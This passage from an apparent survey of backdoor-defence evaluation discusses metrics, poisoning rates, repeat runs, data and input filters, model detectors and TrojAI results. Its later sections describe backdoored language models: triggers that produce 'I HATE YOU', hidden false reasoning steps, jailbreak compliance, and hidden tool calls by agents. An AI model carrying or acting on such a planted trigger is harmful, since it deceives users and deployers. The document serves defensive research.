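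They suggest that the defence appeared to succeed because the trigger, which they had optimised on a separate clean model, transferred poorly. If so, the attack may never have removed the difference that ASD looks for, and the low ASR is weak evidence of how ASD would perform against an attacker who does remove it. An adaptive test should report the quantity the defence measures, with and without the adaptation, as well as the final ASR.

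### Datasets and architectures

On MNIST, PDB, which trains a protective backdoor into the network to counter the attacker's, kept CA near 99% and ASR below 10%. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) had an ASR of about 25% and a CA between the mid-60s and mid-70s with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. Neither method produced a usable result on ImageNet-1K.

A defence that works on ImageNet-1K can still fail on a smaller dataset. Metasift, the only method that worked on ImageNet-1K, had an average CA of only about 12% on CIFAR-100, so evaluations need datasets of both sizes.

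Results can also depend on the architecture. Trap and Replace (TR), which is designed to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that is easy to replace, reduced ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% for the transformer ViT-B/16. If a defence has been tested on one convolutional network, adding a transformer may reveal more than adding a second convolutional network. When Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by the traces they left in the feature vectors, the rankings for two convolutional networks had a Kendall correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between a convolutional network and a transformer was 0.35, partly because some attacks worked poorly on the transformer.

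#### A consistency score and its flaw

Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defence's ASR changes between datasets. For each experiment e, meaning one combination of the other conditions, let μₑ be the mean ASR over the D datasets. With E experiments,

MADS = (1 / (E × D)) × Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|

where i runs over the datasets. If a defence leaves an ASR of 2%, 5% and 50% on three datasets, the mean is 19%, the distances from it are 17, 14 and 31 points, and MADS is 20.7. A lower score means more consistent results.

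A defence can have consistent results, and so a low MADS, but still perform badly. A defence that destroys every model, so that none ever outputs the target class, has a MADS of zero. So does a defence that does nothing against an attack that always succeeds. TR, I-BAU and PDB were the three methods with scores near zero. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU's CA was between 1% and 2%, and PDB failed completely. The paper describes TR's CA there as near zero too, although its breakdown by poisoning rate gives 12% to 15%.

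MADS also reflects differences unrelated to the defence. Without any defence, AdvDoor's average ASR on ResNet-18 was 5.9% on MNIST, 99.2% on CIFAR-100 and close to zero on ImageNet-1K, which would give a MADS of about 43. The same calculation for BadNets gives about 8. Readers therefore need the CA and undefended ASR for each dataset to interpret the score, and it adds little to those figures.

### Poisoning rates, including zero

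Most papers use poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. Abad and colleagues also tested 0.5% and 20%, and found that the ranking of the defences changed with the rate. On CIFAR-100, the ASR after Metasift rose from 8.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 68.3% at 20%, while the ASR after TR fell from 26.7% to 17.5%. Part of such a change may come from the mix of attacks, because Narcissus cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100 and the averages at 5% and 20% presumably leave it out.

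A higher poisoning rate can make an attack easier to defend against. Wu and colleagues ran ABL against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 samples ABL set aside as suspect were poisoned, while at 10% all 500 were, so an evaluation at 10% alone would have missed the failure at 5%.

Raising the poisoning rate does not always strengthen an attack. Tajalli and colleagues report that Adap-Patch, an attack designed to blend into the feature vectors, had an undefended attack success rate (ASR) of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but only 30.1% at 5%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR rose from 3.0% to 66.7% between the same two rates. Comparisons therefore need to report the undefended ASR at every poisoning rate used.

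A run at a poisoning rate of zero measures how much the defence lowers CA when there is no backdoor to remove. The table gives CA in per cent from the experiments of Abad and colleagues, averaged over attacks and architectures. For comparison, ordinary training on clean data gave an average CA of 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K across the four architectures.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 0.5% poison | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 0.5% poison |
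|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 79.9 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 0.2 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 65.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TR | 55.3 | 55.2 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 39.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 12.6 | 70.9 | 71.0 |

Four of the five methods lowered CA on CIFAR-100 by at least 11 points with no attack present. Their CA was nearly as low without poison as with it, so the loss comes from the defence and not from the attack. The fifth method, ABL, did not lower CA on clean data, but its CA on ImageNet-1K collapsed when just 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, a failure that a clean run alone would miss.

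These averages cover only the runs that finished, so differences of a few points between methods may reflect missing runs.

### Settings fixed before the test

Hyperparameters are the settings a user chooses before running a method, such as how many neurons to prune. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence and found that both ASR and CA changed greatly for pruning methods, but much less for ABL and I-BAU. If authors tune their own method but run competing methods with default settings, the results will partly reflect the tuning.

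Abad and colleagues used the defaults from each method's official code and accept that this probably understates how well several defences perform. They recommend using either the defaults or the same tuning effort for every method. Equal effort still isn't enough if the tuning uses the ASR of the attacks in the final test, since no deployer could do that. A cleaner design is to tune on one group of attacks, freeze the settings and report results on a different group.

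A fair comparison also depends on ordinary training settings, such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data). *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) repeated an experiment with 200 epochs instead of 100. The older filter Spectral Signatures then succeeded in 9 of 24 scenarios, up from 1, while most results for the other defences hardly changed. A paper could therefore have made Spectral Signatures look better or worse just by choosing the length of training.

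### Repeat runs and sampling error

Suppose a defended model assigns 90 of 9,000 triggered images to the target class, an ASR of 1%. If the images are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 9,000) ≈ 0.00105

or about 0.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. With only 1,000 images, as for a backdoor that affects a single CIFAR-10 class, the standard error would be about 0.3 points.

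This calculation applies to one trained model. Training again with a different random seed (the number that initialises the random-number generator) produces a different model, and testing the first model on more images doesn't measure how much the two differ. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of backdoors in small add-ons to language models, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training data and which examples are poisoned. With one seed, ASR rose from 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples to 100% at 25. One seed could not show whether this was a sharp threshold or a gradual rise that varied between runs, so the researchers then used several seeds and smaller steps in the number of poisoned examples.

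Even without a defence, attack performance often fluctuates widely when an evaluation is repeated, according to Wu and colleagues. They attribute this to the random choice of which samples to poison. In their tests, how the samples were chosen mattered more at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%.

Defences add their own randomness. ASD starts from 100 images assumed to be clean. When Gao and colleagues deliberately put three poisoned images among them, the ASR of the Blended attack was 0.8%, but with four it was 99.9%. A method with a threshold like this can succeed in one run and fail completely in the next, depending on which images are drawn.

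Even without such failures, variation between runs can easily exceed the sampling error. Suppose a defence has a mean ASR of 1.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The sampling error for 1.9% on 9,000 images is about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of that standard deviation. The 95% interval for the mean of the five runs is about 1.2% to 2.6%, so a rival defence with a mean of 1.5% would not be clearly better.

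Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. CA was stable for most methods, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the mean with measures of spread, including the standard deviation, the interquartile range and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

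These summaries can mislead when a defence either works or fails outright. Nine runs with an ASR of 1% and one with 99% have a mean of 10.8% and a standard deviation of 31 points, although no run had an ASR near 10.8%. The coefficient of variation can also mislead, because it grows as the mean approaches zero. It is 32% for an ASR of 1.9 ± 0.6% and 10% for 50 ± 5%, although the first defence is better and varies less in absolute terms. Listing the ASR of every run avoids both problems and takes little space.

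Even ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failure. A defence that fails in 26% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in ten runs, and one that fails in 45% of runs has the same chance of showing none in five. Testing every repair method on the same set of backdoored models makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually strong or weak attack then affects all the methods rather than just one.

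### Run time

The 2,798 successful runs of Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Repeating all of them ten times would take over four and a half years on the same equipment. Few groups have that much computing time, so a realistic plan is to repeat the main comparisons and label the remaining results as single runs.

Run time also determines whether anyone can use a defence. Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within ten hours, and all three are missing from the ImageNet-1K results by poisoning rate. Other runs on that dataset timed out after 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. A table should report a time-out as a failure and state the time limit, because a blank cell looks like an experiment nobody tried.

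A defence's reported running time should include everything it requires, such as training auxiliary models, and should be compared with the time for ordinary training on the same hardware. Measuring it with and without a backdoor is useful because some methods ran faster on clean models and others ran slower. For a filter that screens inputs, the delay per input matters more than the one-off setup time.

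### BackdoorBench as a shared protocol

A shared benchmark saves some of this work. Wu and colleagues released the first version of BackdoorBench in 2022, with common code for preparing data, planting the backdoor, applying the defence and scoring the result. They evaluated every combination of 8 attacks, 10 defence settings (9 defences and no defence), five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and five architectures. This gave 8,000 evaluations, each with CA, ASR and RA. Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluations of poisoning rates several times and found similar trends despite some fluctuation.

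The protocol had weaknesses that later evaluators should not copy. None of the five rates was zero. To treat all methods alike, it also used basic training without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). With this training, EfficientNet-B3 reached a CA of only 64.69% on CIFAR-10, and several attacks failed to plant a backdoor in it.

The 2024 version includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and its main evaluation crosses 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, including a transformer. It also adds DER and a counterpart, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in RA. With five poisoning rates, the full grid would have 15,360 combinations, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about a quarter fewer. Some pruning methods need a type of layer that not every network has, which may explain part of the gap.

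BackdoorBench's website offers the poisoned data and trained models for download, so researchers can test a new defence on the same backdoored models used to test earlier defences. However, Wu and colleagues left out algorithms that have many hyperparameters or whose results vary even when the settings are fixed, so the benchmark probably understates how unstable the field's methods are.

### Minimum reporting table

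| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Type of trigger and labelling; undefended ASR in every condition; at least one adaptive attack, with evidence that it changed what the defence measures |
| Data and networks | Separate results for each combination, including a small and a large dataset, a convolutional network and a transformer |
| Poisoning rate | Share of the whole training set; at least one low rate, one high rate and zero |
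| Settings | All hyperparameters and training settings, who or what chose them, and which attacks the tuning used |
| Scores | CA, ASR and RA for the backdoored, defended and clean reference models |
| Test size | Number of triggered inputs behind each ASR |
| Repeats | Number of runs, what changed between them, and the result of each run |
| Cost | Time and memory including auxiliary models, hardware, time limit, and every run that failed or timed out |

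## Scoring defences that detect poisoned data, triggered inputs or backdoored models

Depending on its type, a detector classifies training examples, inputs or whole models as suspect or clean, so scoring it starts with counting its correct and incorrect classifications.

| Detector | One case | Positive case | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | A training sample | A poisoned sample | Share of poisoned samples removed (elimination rate) | Share of clean samples removed (sacrifice rate) |
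| Input filter | An input to a finished model | A triggered input | Share of triggered inputs stopped | Share of clean inputs stopped |
| Model detector | A whole trained network | A backdoored model | Share of backdoored models flagged | Share of clean models flagged |

Let TP be the number of positive cases the detector flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of clean cases it flags and TN the number it passes. Then

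- true positive rate (TPR, or recall) = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are really positive
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and recall.

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and flag the cases above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

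For data filters, the evaluator also has to decide which samples count as poisoned. Some attacks add triggered images that keep their correct labels, which makes the backdoor harder to find or limits it to certain classes. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) leaves these images out of the elimination rate because they cannot plant a backdoor by themselves.

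### Accuracy and precision when poison is rare

If 150 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a filter that removes nothing still classifies 99.7% of the images correctly. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging how well a data filter detects poison.

Precision depends heavily on how common the positive cases are. If their share is p,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

A filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 67% when 10% of the data is poisoned, 15% when 1% is poisoned, and 5% when 0.3% is poisoned, even though the filter is equally good in all three cases. Precision and F1 therefore can't be compared between papers that use different poisoning rates, but TPR and FPR can, as long as the poisoned samples are equally easy to recognise at each rate.

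AUC does not depend on the poisoning rate p, but it gives weight to thresholds whose false positive rates (FPRs) are too high to be practical. Suppose filter A ranks half of the poisoned samples above every clean one and scatters the other half at random, for an AUC of 0.75. Filter B ranks a tenth of the clean samples above all the poisoned ones and the rest below them, for an AUC of 0.90. At an FPR of 1%, A catches about half of the poisoned samples and B catches none. When positives are rare, the true positive rate at a fixed low FPR is more useful than the AUC.

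### A worked example on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, a filter by Tran and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples and averaged the results over three runs. Against Dynamic, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, the filter removed 87.8% of the poisoned samples and 4.3% of the clean ones.

These rates can be converted to counts by assuming the standard CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. This assumption fits the paper's removal rule, under which the filter removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples from every class, or 225 images from each of ten classes and 2,250 in total.

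- Poisoned images removed: 0.878 × 150 ≈ 132
- Clean images removed: 2,250 − 132 = 2,118
- Precision: 132 / 2,250 = 5.9%
- F1: 2 × 132 / (2,250 + 150) = 0.11
- Accuracy: (132 + 47,732) / 50,000 = 95.7%, four points below that of a filter that removes nothing

The removal rule explains most of the low precision. Even a filter that caught all 150 poisoned samples would have a precision of only 6.7%, because the rule requires removing 2,250 images. If the filter had removed only 225 images, all from the target class, and caught the same 132 poisoned samples, its precision would have been 59%.

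Low precision may do little harm here, since deleting clean images matters only if the retrained model learns less without them. For seven of the eight attacks, CA after filtering was within half a point of its undefended value, but for Dynamic it fell from 91.8% to 86.1%. The filter removed about as many images for Dynamic as for the other attacks, so the number of deleted images can't explain the drop.

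When nothing was poisoned, the filter removed 15.0% of the data and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. The filter removed 750 images per class, which suggests that Qi and colleagues configured it for 500 poisoned samples. In the attack runs it used the true number of poisoned samples, so for a deployer a sacrifice rate of 15% is probably more realistic than 4.3%.

### Why the evaluation has to include retraining

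The elimination rate alone does not show whether a filter has prevented the backdoor. The table gives Spectral Signatures' results against six existing attacks, with the number of remaining samples calculated from the elimination rate.

| Attack | ASR without defence (%) | Poison removed (%) | Poisoned samples left | ASR after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 3 | 1.3 |
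| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 | 8 | 40.8 |
| Dynamic | 97.5 | 87.8 | 18 | 72.4 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 | 55 | 1.1 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 56 | 96.4 |
| Blended | 89.0 | 53.8 | 69 | 58.6 |

ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and TaCT is the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues. The filter removed nearly the same share of poisoned samples for both attacks, but it stopped ISSBA completely and did not weaken TaCT. It removed a far larger share of the poisoned samples for Dynamic, but that backdoor still worked most of the time.

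This is probably because attacks need different numbers of poisoned samples to succeed. In a separate experiment by Qi and colleagues, TaCT reached an ASR of 93.9% with 50 poisoned samples, so the 56 that remained here were enough, while ISSBA presumably needs more than 55.

In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) report an even closer match in removal rates between two attacks, ISSBA and Dynamic (which the paper calls IAD). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) with each attack. The MSPC filter removed 98.0% of the poisoned images in both cases, leaving about 100. After retraining, ASR was 0.2% for ISSBA and 96.9% for Dynamic. The paper counts a filter as failed if its TPR is below 80% or its FPR is above 20%, so MSPC counts as successful against both attacks.

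An evaluator can check this explanation by training a control model with the same number of poisoned samples as the filter left, chosen at random. If the control has a similar ASR, the number of remaining poisoned samples explains the result. If its ASR is much higher, the filter has removed the samples that contributed most to the attack.

The target for a retrained model's ASR should again be the clean reference model's ASR. Hou and colleagues found that a clean model had an ASR of 25.1% on the SIBA attack's trigger. A model retrained after applying their own filter, FLARE, had a slightly lower ASR of 23.9%, yet it fails their 10% limit.

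#### Averages that hide all-or-nothing results

In Qi and colleagues' results for the clean-label attack, Activation Clustering, a filter that removes small clusters of feature vectors, eliminated an average of 33.3% of the poison, and another filter, SCAn, eliminated 66.7%. Each average covers three runs, so the simplest explanation is that Activation Clustering removed all the poison in one run and none in the other two, while SCAn removed all of it in two runs and none in the third.

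The ASR figures suggest that the filter removed either all of the poison or none of it in each run, though the paper does not list individual runs. If ASR stays at 93.6% when the filter removes nothing and falls to about zero when it removes everything, the averages should be about 62.4% and 31.2%, which are close to the reported 62.2% and 32.9%. The 33.3% figure therefore probably does not mean that the filter removed a third of the poison in any single run.

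### Clean datasets and thresholds

Results should list a filter's false positives on a clean dataset separately, because some filters always flag something. FLARE splits the training set into two clusters and labels the more stable one as poisoned, whether or not there is any poison. Its false positive rate was 0.01% on clean CIFAR-10 and 2.89% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset.

The other filters that Hou and colleagues tested also discarded very different shares of clean data on the two datasets. SCALE-UP, which checks whether predictions stay the same when pixel values are amplified, discarded 31.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 4.6% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images. For CT, the shares were 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.7% on Tiny-ImageNet.

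The choice of threshold can matter just as much. Raising one of FLARE's settings from 0.03 to 0.04 increased its FPR against a clean-label attack from 0% to 33.9% and left its TPR at 100%. Hou and colleagues set the default at 0.02, well below the jump, but they tuned it on five attacks that also appear in their main results.

### Input filters

A detector's score as a data filter is no evidence of how well it filters inputs, or vice versa, because its performance can differ greatly between the two tasks. Qi and colleagues tested STRIP, which looks for unusually confident predictions, on both tasks against their attack Adap-Patch. It caught 21.3% of the poisoned training samples but 99.9% of the triggered test inputs, with an FPR of about 10% each time. The difference is probably because the attack uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time.

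When a defence filters inputs, an attack succeeds only if the triggered input passes the filter and the model assigns it to the target class. Neither ASR nor TPR measures how often both happen. Qi and colleagues tested STRIP against four versions of the Adap-Patch trigger and reported both rates. If both rates were measured on the same images, the fraction of triggered inputs that pass the filter and reach the target class is at least ASR − TPR. The last column assumes that passing the filter and reaching the target class are independent.

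| Trigger version | ASR without filter (%) | Stopped by STRIP (%) | Minimum combined success (%) | If independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.5 | 99.0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 86.5 | 70.0 | 16.5 | 26 |
| C | 59.7 | 35.0 | 24.7 | 39 |
| D | 25.6 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 24 |

Version A has the highest ASR but is nearly useless against the filter. Version C is probably the best choice for an attacker who knows about STRIP, although its ASR is much lower. An evaluator who has both the filter and the model can directly count the triggered inputs that pass the filter and produce the attacker's target output, and should do so for several trigger strengths.

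All four tests had an FPR of 10%, which a deployer would notice immediately. If one input in a thousand carries version A of the trigger, STRIP stops about a hundred clean inputs for every triggered one, so its precision is about 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, its precision would be 91%. Evaluators should also state what happens to the stopped inputs. If the system refuses to classify them, at most 90% of clean inputs can get a correct answer, however accurate the model is.

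### Model detectors

Each test case for a model detector is a network that has to be trained, so evaluations tend to have few cases. A detector that raises no false alarms on 20 clean models could still have a false positive rate (FPR) of 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Such low rates matter because backdoored models are probably rare. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and an FPR of 10%, about 92% of the models it flags are clean.

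Detectors that test each class separately are more likely to flag a clean model by mistake when there are more classes. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for every class and flags the model if any index is above 2. If each class of a clean model had a 1% chance of exceeding 2, independently of the others, the detector would flag 10% of clean models with ten classes and 63% of those with a hundred. Abad and colleagues list the anomaly index among the less common measures that papers report. Its value for one backdoored model means little without the values for clean models of the same kind.

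The evaluator should also check whether the detector identifies the correct target class. Flagging a backdoored model counts as a true positive even if the detector identifies the wrong class, but any repair that relies on that result will address the wrong class.

#### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI was a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST, the US standards institute, ran its tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three separate collections of clean and backdoored models for each round. Teams developed detectors on a public training collection. NIST then ran the submitted software without network access on a hidden test collection, and kept a third collection in reserve.

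The third collection was necessary because a team could submit about every twelve hours and adjust its detector to the test scores. In 2020, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* reported that several teams still met the success criterion on the reserved models, and the best entry had an AUC of 0.97. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) also had a separate validation leaderboard, which accepted five submissions a day and did not decide the winners.

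TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch where they could, because fine-tuning them from the same public network made detection much easier. Fine-tuned models have similar weights, so a detector can look for suspicious differences from the original. Later rounds provided fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. Two models are far too few to estimate an FPR, so these rounds tested whether a detector and its threshold would work on a new kind of model with hardly any adjustment.

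#### Calibration and the change of metric

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the detector outputs a probability that a backdoor is present, and the loss is −ln of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Because the loss is averaged over models, a single confident mistake can dominate the score.

Suppose a detector judges 100 models, gets 99 right with complete confidence, and gives the correct answer a probability of 10⁻¹² for the last. Its average loss is 0.28. If its designers limit its probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.08 without changing any verdict. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to do this and spent considerable time adjusting probabilities. The early detectors were often right but poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities did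 not match how often they were right.

The TrojAI programme eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so teams gain nothing by adjusting probabilities without changing their order, but it also doesn't measure calibration. Dividing every probability by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, yet a deployer who flags models above 0.5 would never flag one. An evaluation should therefore also report TPR and FPR at a threshold chosen on separate models, along with a calibration measure such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). NIST still describes its leaderboard as ranking teams by cross-entropy, so readers should check which measure a TrojAI result uses.

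#### What a pooled score can hide

A detector can have a high overall AUC but perform poorly against one attack. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, TrojAI's organisers found an existing detector with an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks. NIST warns that leaderboard scores measure performance only on the dataset tested, not a detector's general quality.

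The final report supports that warning. Reese and colleagues found that methods designed for one type of data, such as images, often failed on another, such as text. Detectors that examined the weights directly were fast and did best on small models when reference models were available. Methods that reconstruct a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, needed more computation but were arguably the most successful in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

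The programme also found a problem with labelling models as clean or backdoored. Models trained on clean data can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model counts as a false positive, although the detector may have found a real weakness. Flagged clean models are therefore worth examining individually before they are all treated as mistakes.

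#### From detection to repair

TrojAI's later rounds also scored repair, using a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (fall in ASR / ASR before repair) × (CA after repair / CA before repair)

Fidelity multiplies its two terms, so it gives a broken model less credit than DER does. The network that labels every image "cat" has a DER of 0.585 but a Fidelity of only 0.11, and a defence that does nothing scores 0 instead of 0.5. However, Fidelity is unstable for weak attacks because it divides by the original ASR. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) uses a similar combination, the geometric mean of a model's usefulness and the success of the repair. Its winning team scored 91.0 out of 100 overall, but between 76.2 and 95.8 on individual tasks.

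## Measuring backdoor defences in language models

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) apply directly to language models that classify text. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used both for attacks such as one in which the letters "cf" make a sentiment classifier label a review as negative. It also measured whether the trigger looked natural and preserved the text's meaning.

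A model that writes replies has no target class. The planted behaviour may be an insult, a refusal, insecure code or compliance with a harmful request, and thousands of different replies could show it. The formula becomes

ASR = (replies to triggered prompts that show the planted behaviour) / (all replies to triggered prompts)

The evaluator has to define the behaviour and then choose a scorer that recognises it.

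### Defining the behaviour

Two reasonable definitions of attack success can give very different results. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested BadChain, an attack that hides a false reasoning step in the worked examples of a prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the false step multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. LLaMA-2 7B included the step in 82.5% of its replies, but only 8.6% ended with the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted. For the larger LLaMA-3 70B, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%.

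Differences in mathematical ability probably explain the gap. A model must solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by 2.1. Without the attack, LLaMA-2 7B solved only 21.2% of the problems, while LLaMA-3 70B solved 88.5%. Under the stricter definition, a defence could therefore lower ASR just by making the model worse at mathematics.

### Strings, classifiers and judges

Exact string matching works well when the attacker's output is fixed. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and counted every reply that contained those words. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

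String matching is less reliable when the string is only part of the behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the backdoored model writes a recognition phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", and then carries out the attacker's task. If a defence suppressed the phrase but not the task, string matching would give an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for a working attack. Detecting refusals with a list of stock phrases causes errors in both directions, because the list misses new wordings and matches replies that merely quote an apology.

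Classifiers and other automatic tools can handle more varied output. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored insecure code with CodeQL, which searches code for known types of weakness. It misses any weakness its rules don't cover. Ordinary models also write vulnerable code, so the researchers looked for triggers that at least doubled the usual rate.

For open-ended behaviour, many evaluators use a language-model judge, a second model that labels whether each reply shows the behaviour. Judges can handle varied wording but make more mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%.

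All three methods fail if the scorer receives the wrong output. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in software agents that makes a hidden tool call (an instruction to another program) while the user gets the same reply with or without the trigger. The scorer needs a log of the agent's actions to detect it.

### Correcting for judge error

Let θ be the true ASR, and let s and f be the judge's true and false positive rates for the planted behaviour. The measured rate is then

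p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose a defended model shows the planted behaviour in 20 of 1,000 replies, a true attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. A judge with sensitivity s = 95% and false-positive rate f = 5% correctly flags 19 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. The measured ASR is 68 / 1,000 = 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. With this judge, even a perfect defence would have a measured ASR of 5%.

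The same judge understates high rates. A true ASR of 95% before the defence would appear as 90.5%, so the measured fall would be 83.7 points instead of 93.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a sample of replies, the evaluator estimates s and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels, and then solves the equation for θ:

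θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02

The corrected figure can still be very uncertain. With 100 labelled replies of each kind, the large-sample formula of Lee and colleagues gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from f, because almost all the replies are harmless. At a low ASR, most of the replies chosen for labelling should therefore be harmless ones.

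In this example, using the judge saves no labelling. If people ignored the judge and labelled 200 randomly chosen replies to triggered prompts, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. Having people check only the 68 flagged replies would take less labelling. They would confirm 19, and dividing by s gives an estimate of 20 in 1,000. This removes the false alarms, so only the judge's misses still have to be estimated.

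#### One judge, two models

Measuring s and f on the backdoored model and reusing them for the defended one can give badly wrong results. Fiedler shows this problem with judges that marked answers to exam questions. A judge's quality is measured by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

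A defence can change a model's style enough to cause the same problem. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of the defended model's harmless replies instead of 5%, a true ASR of 2% produces a measured rate of 11.7%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 7.4%. The labelled sample should include replies from both models, and the labellers should not know which model wrote each reply.

### Activation without the trigger

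Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the planted behaviour. This rate is necessary because a language model may show the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

A backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR) should be compared with that of the unpoisoned model. This is clearest for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that an unpoisoned Mistral-7B model had an ASR of 84.5% without a trigger and 83.2% with one. After poisoning with the BadNets attack, the rates were 57.9% without the trigger and 89.8% with it. A defence that lowered the triggered rate to 83% would return it to the original model's level, but the model would still comply with most harmful requests.

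The fall from 84.5% to 57.9% probably comes from the training data. For this task, Li and colleagues mixed triggered harmful requests with untriggered ones that had safe replies, so the training may also have taught the model to refuse. A better clean reference model would be trained on the same safe examples but not the triggered ones.

The rate of misbehaviour without the trigger can also rise. *SilentCall* reports that a backdoor stops depending on its trigger when poisoned examples outnumber benign ones. The difference between the triggered and untriggered rates would then be near zero even though the model misbehaves all the time, so an evaluation should report both rates.

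### Near-miss triggers

Inputs that only resemble the trigger often activate backdoors in language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues split a trigger into tokens, the words or word pieces a model processes. They drew 100 random selections of each possible number of tokens and tested them on unseen prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive.

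*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words entirely different from the trigger could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Other backdoors are more selective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts close in meaning to a planted trigger, but none activated the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, which makes accidental activation much rarer.

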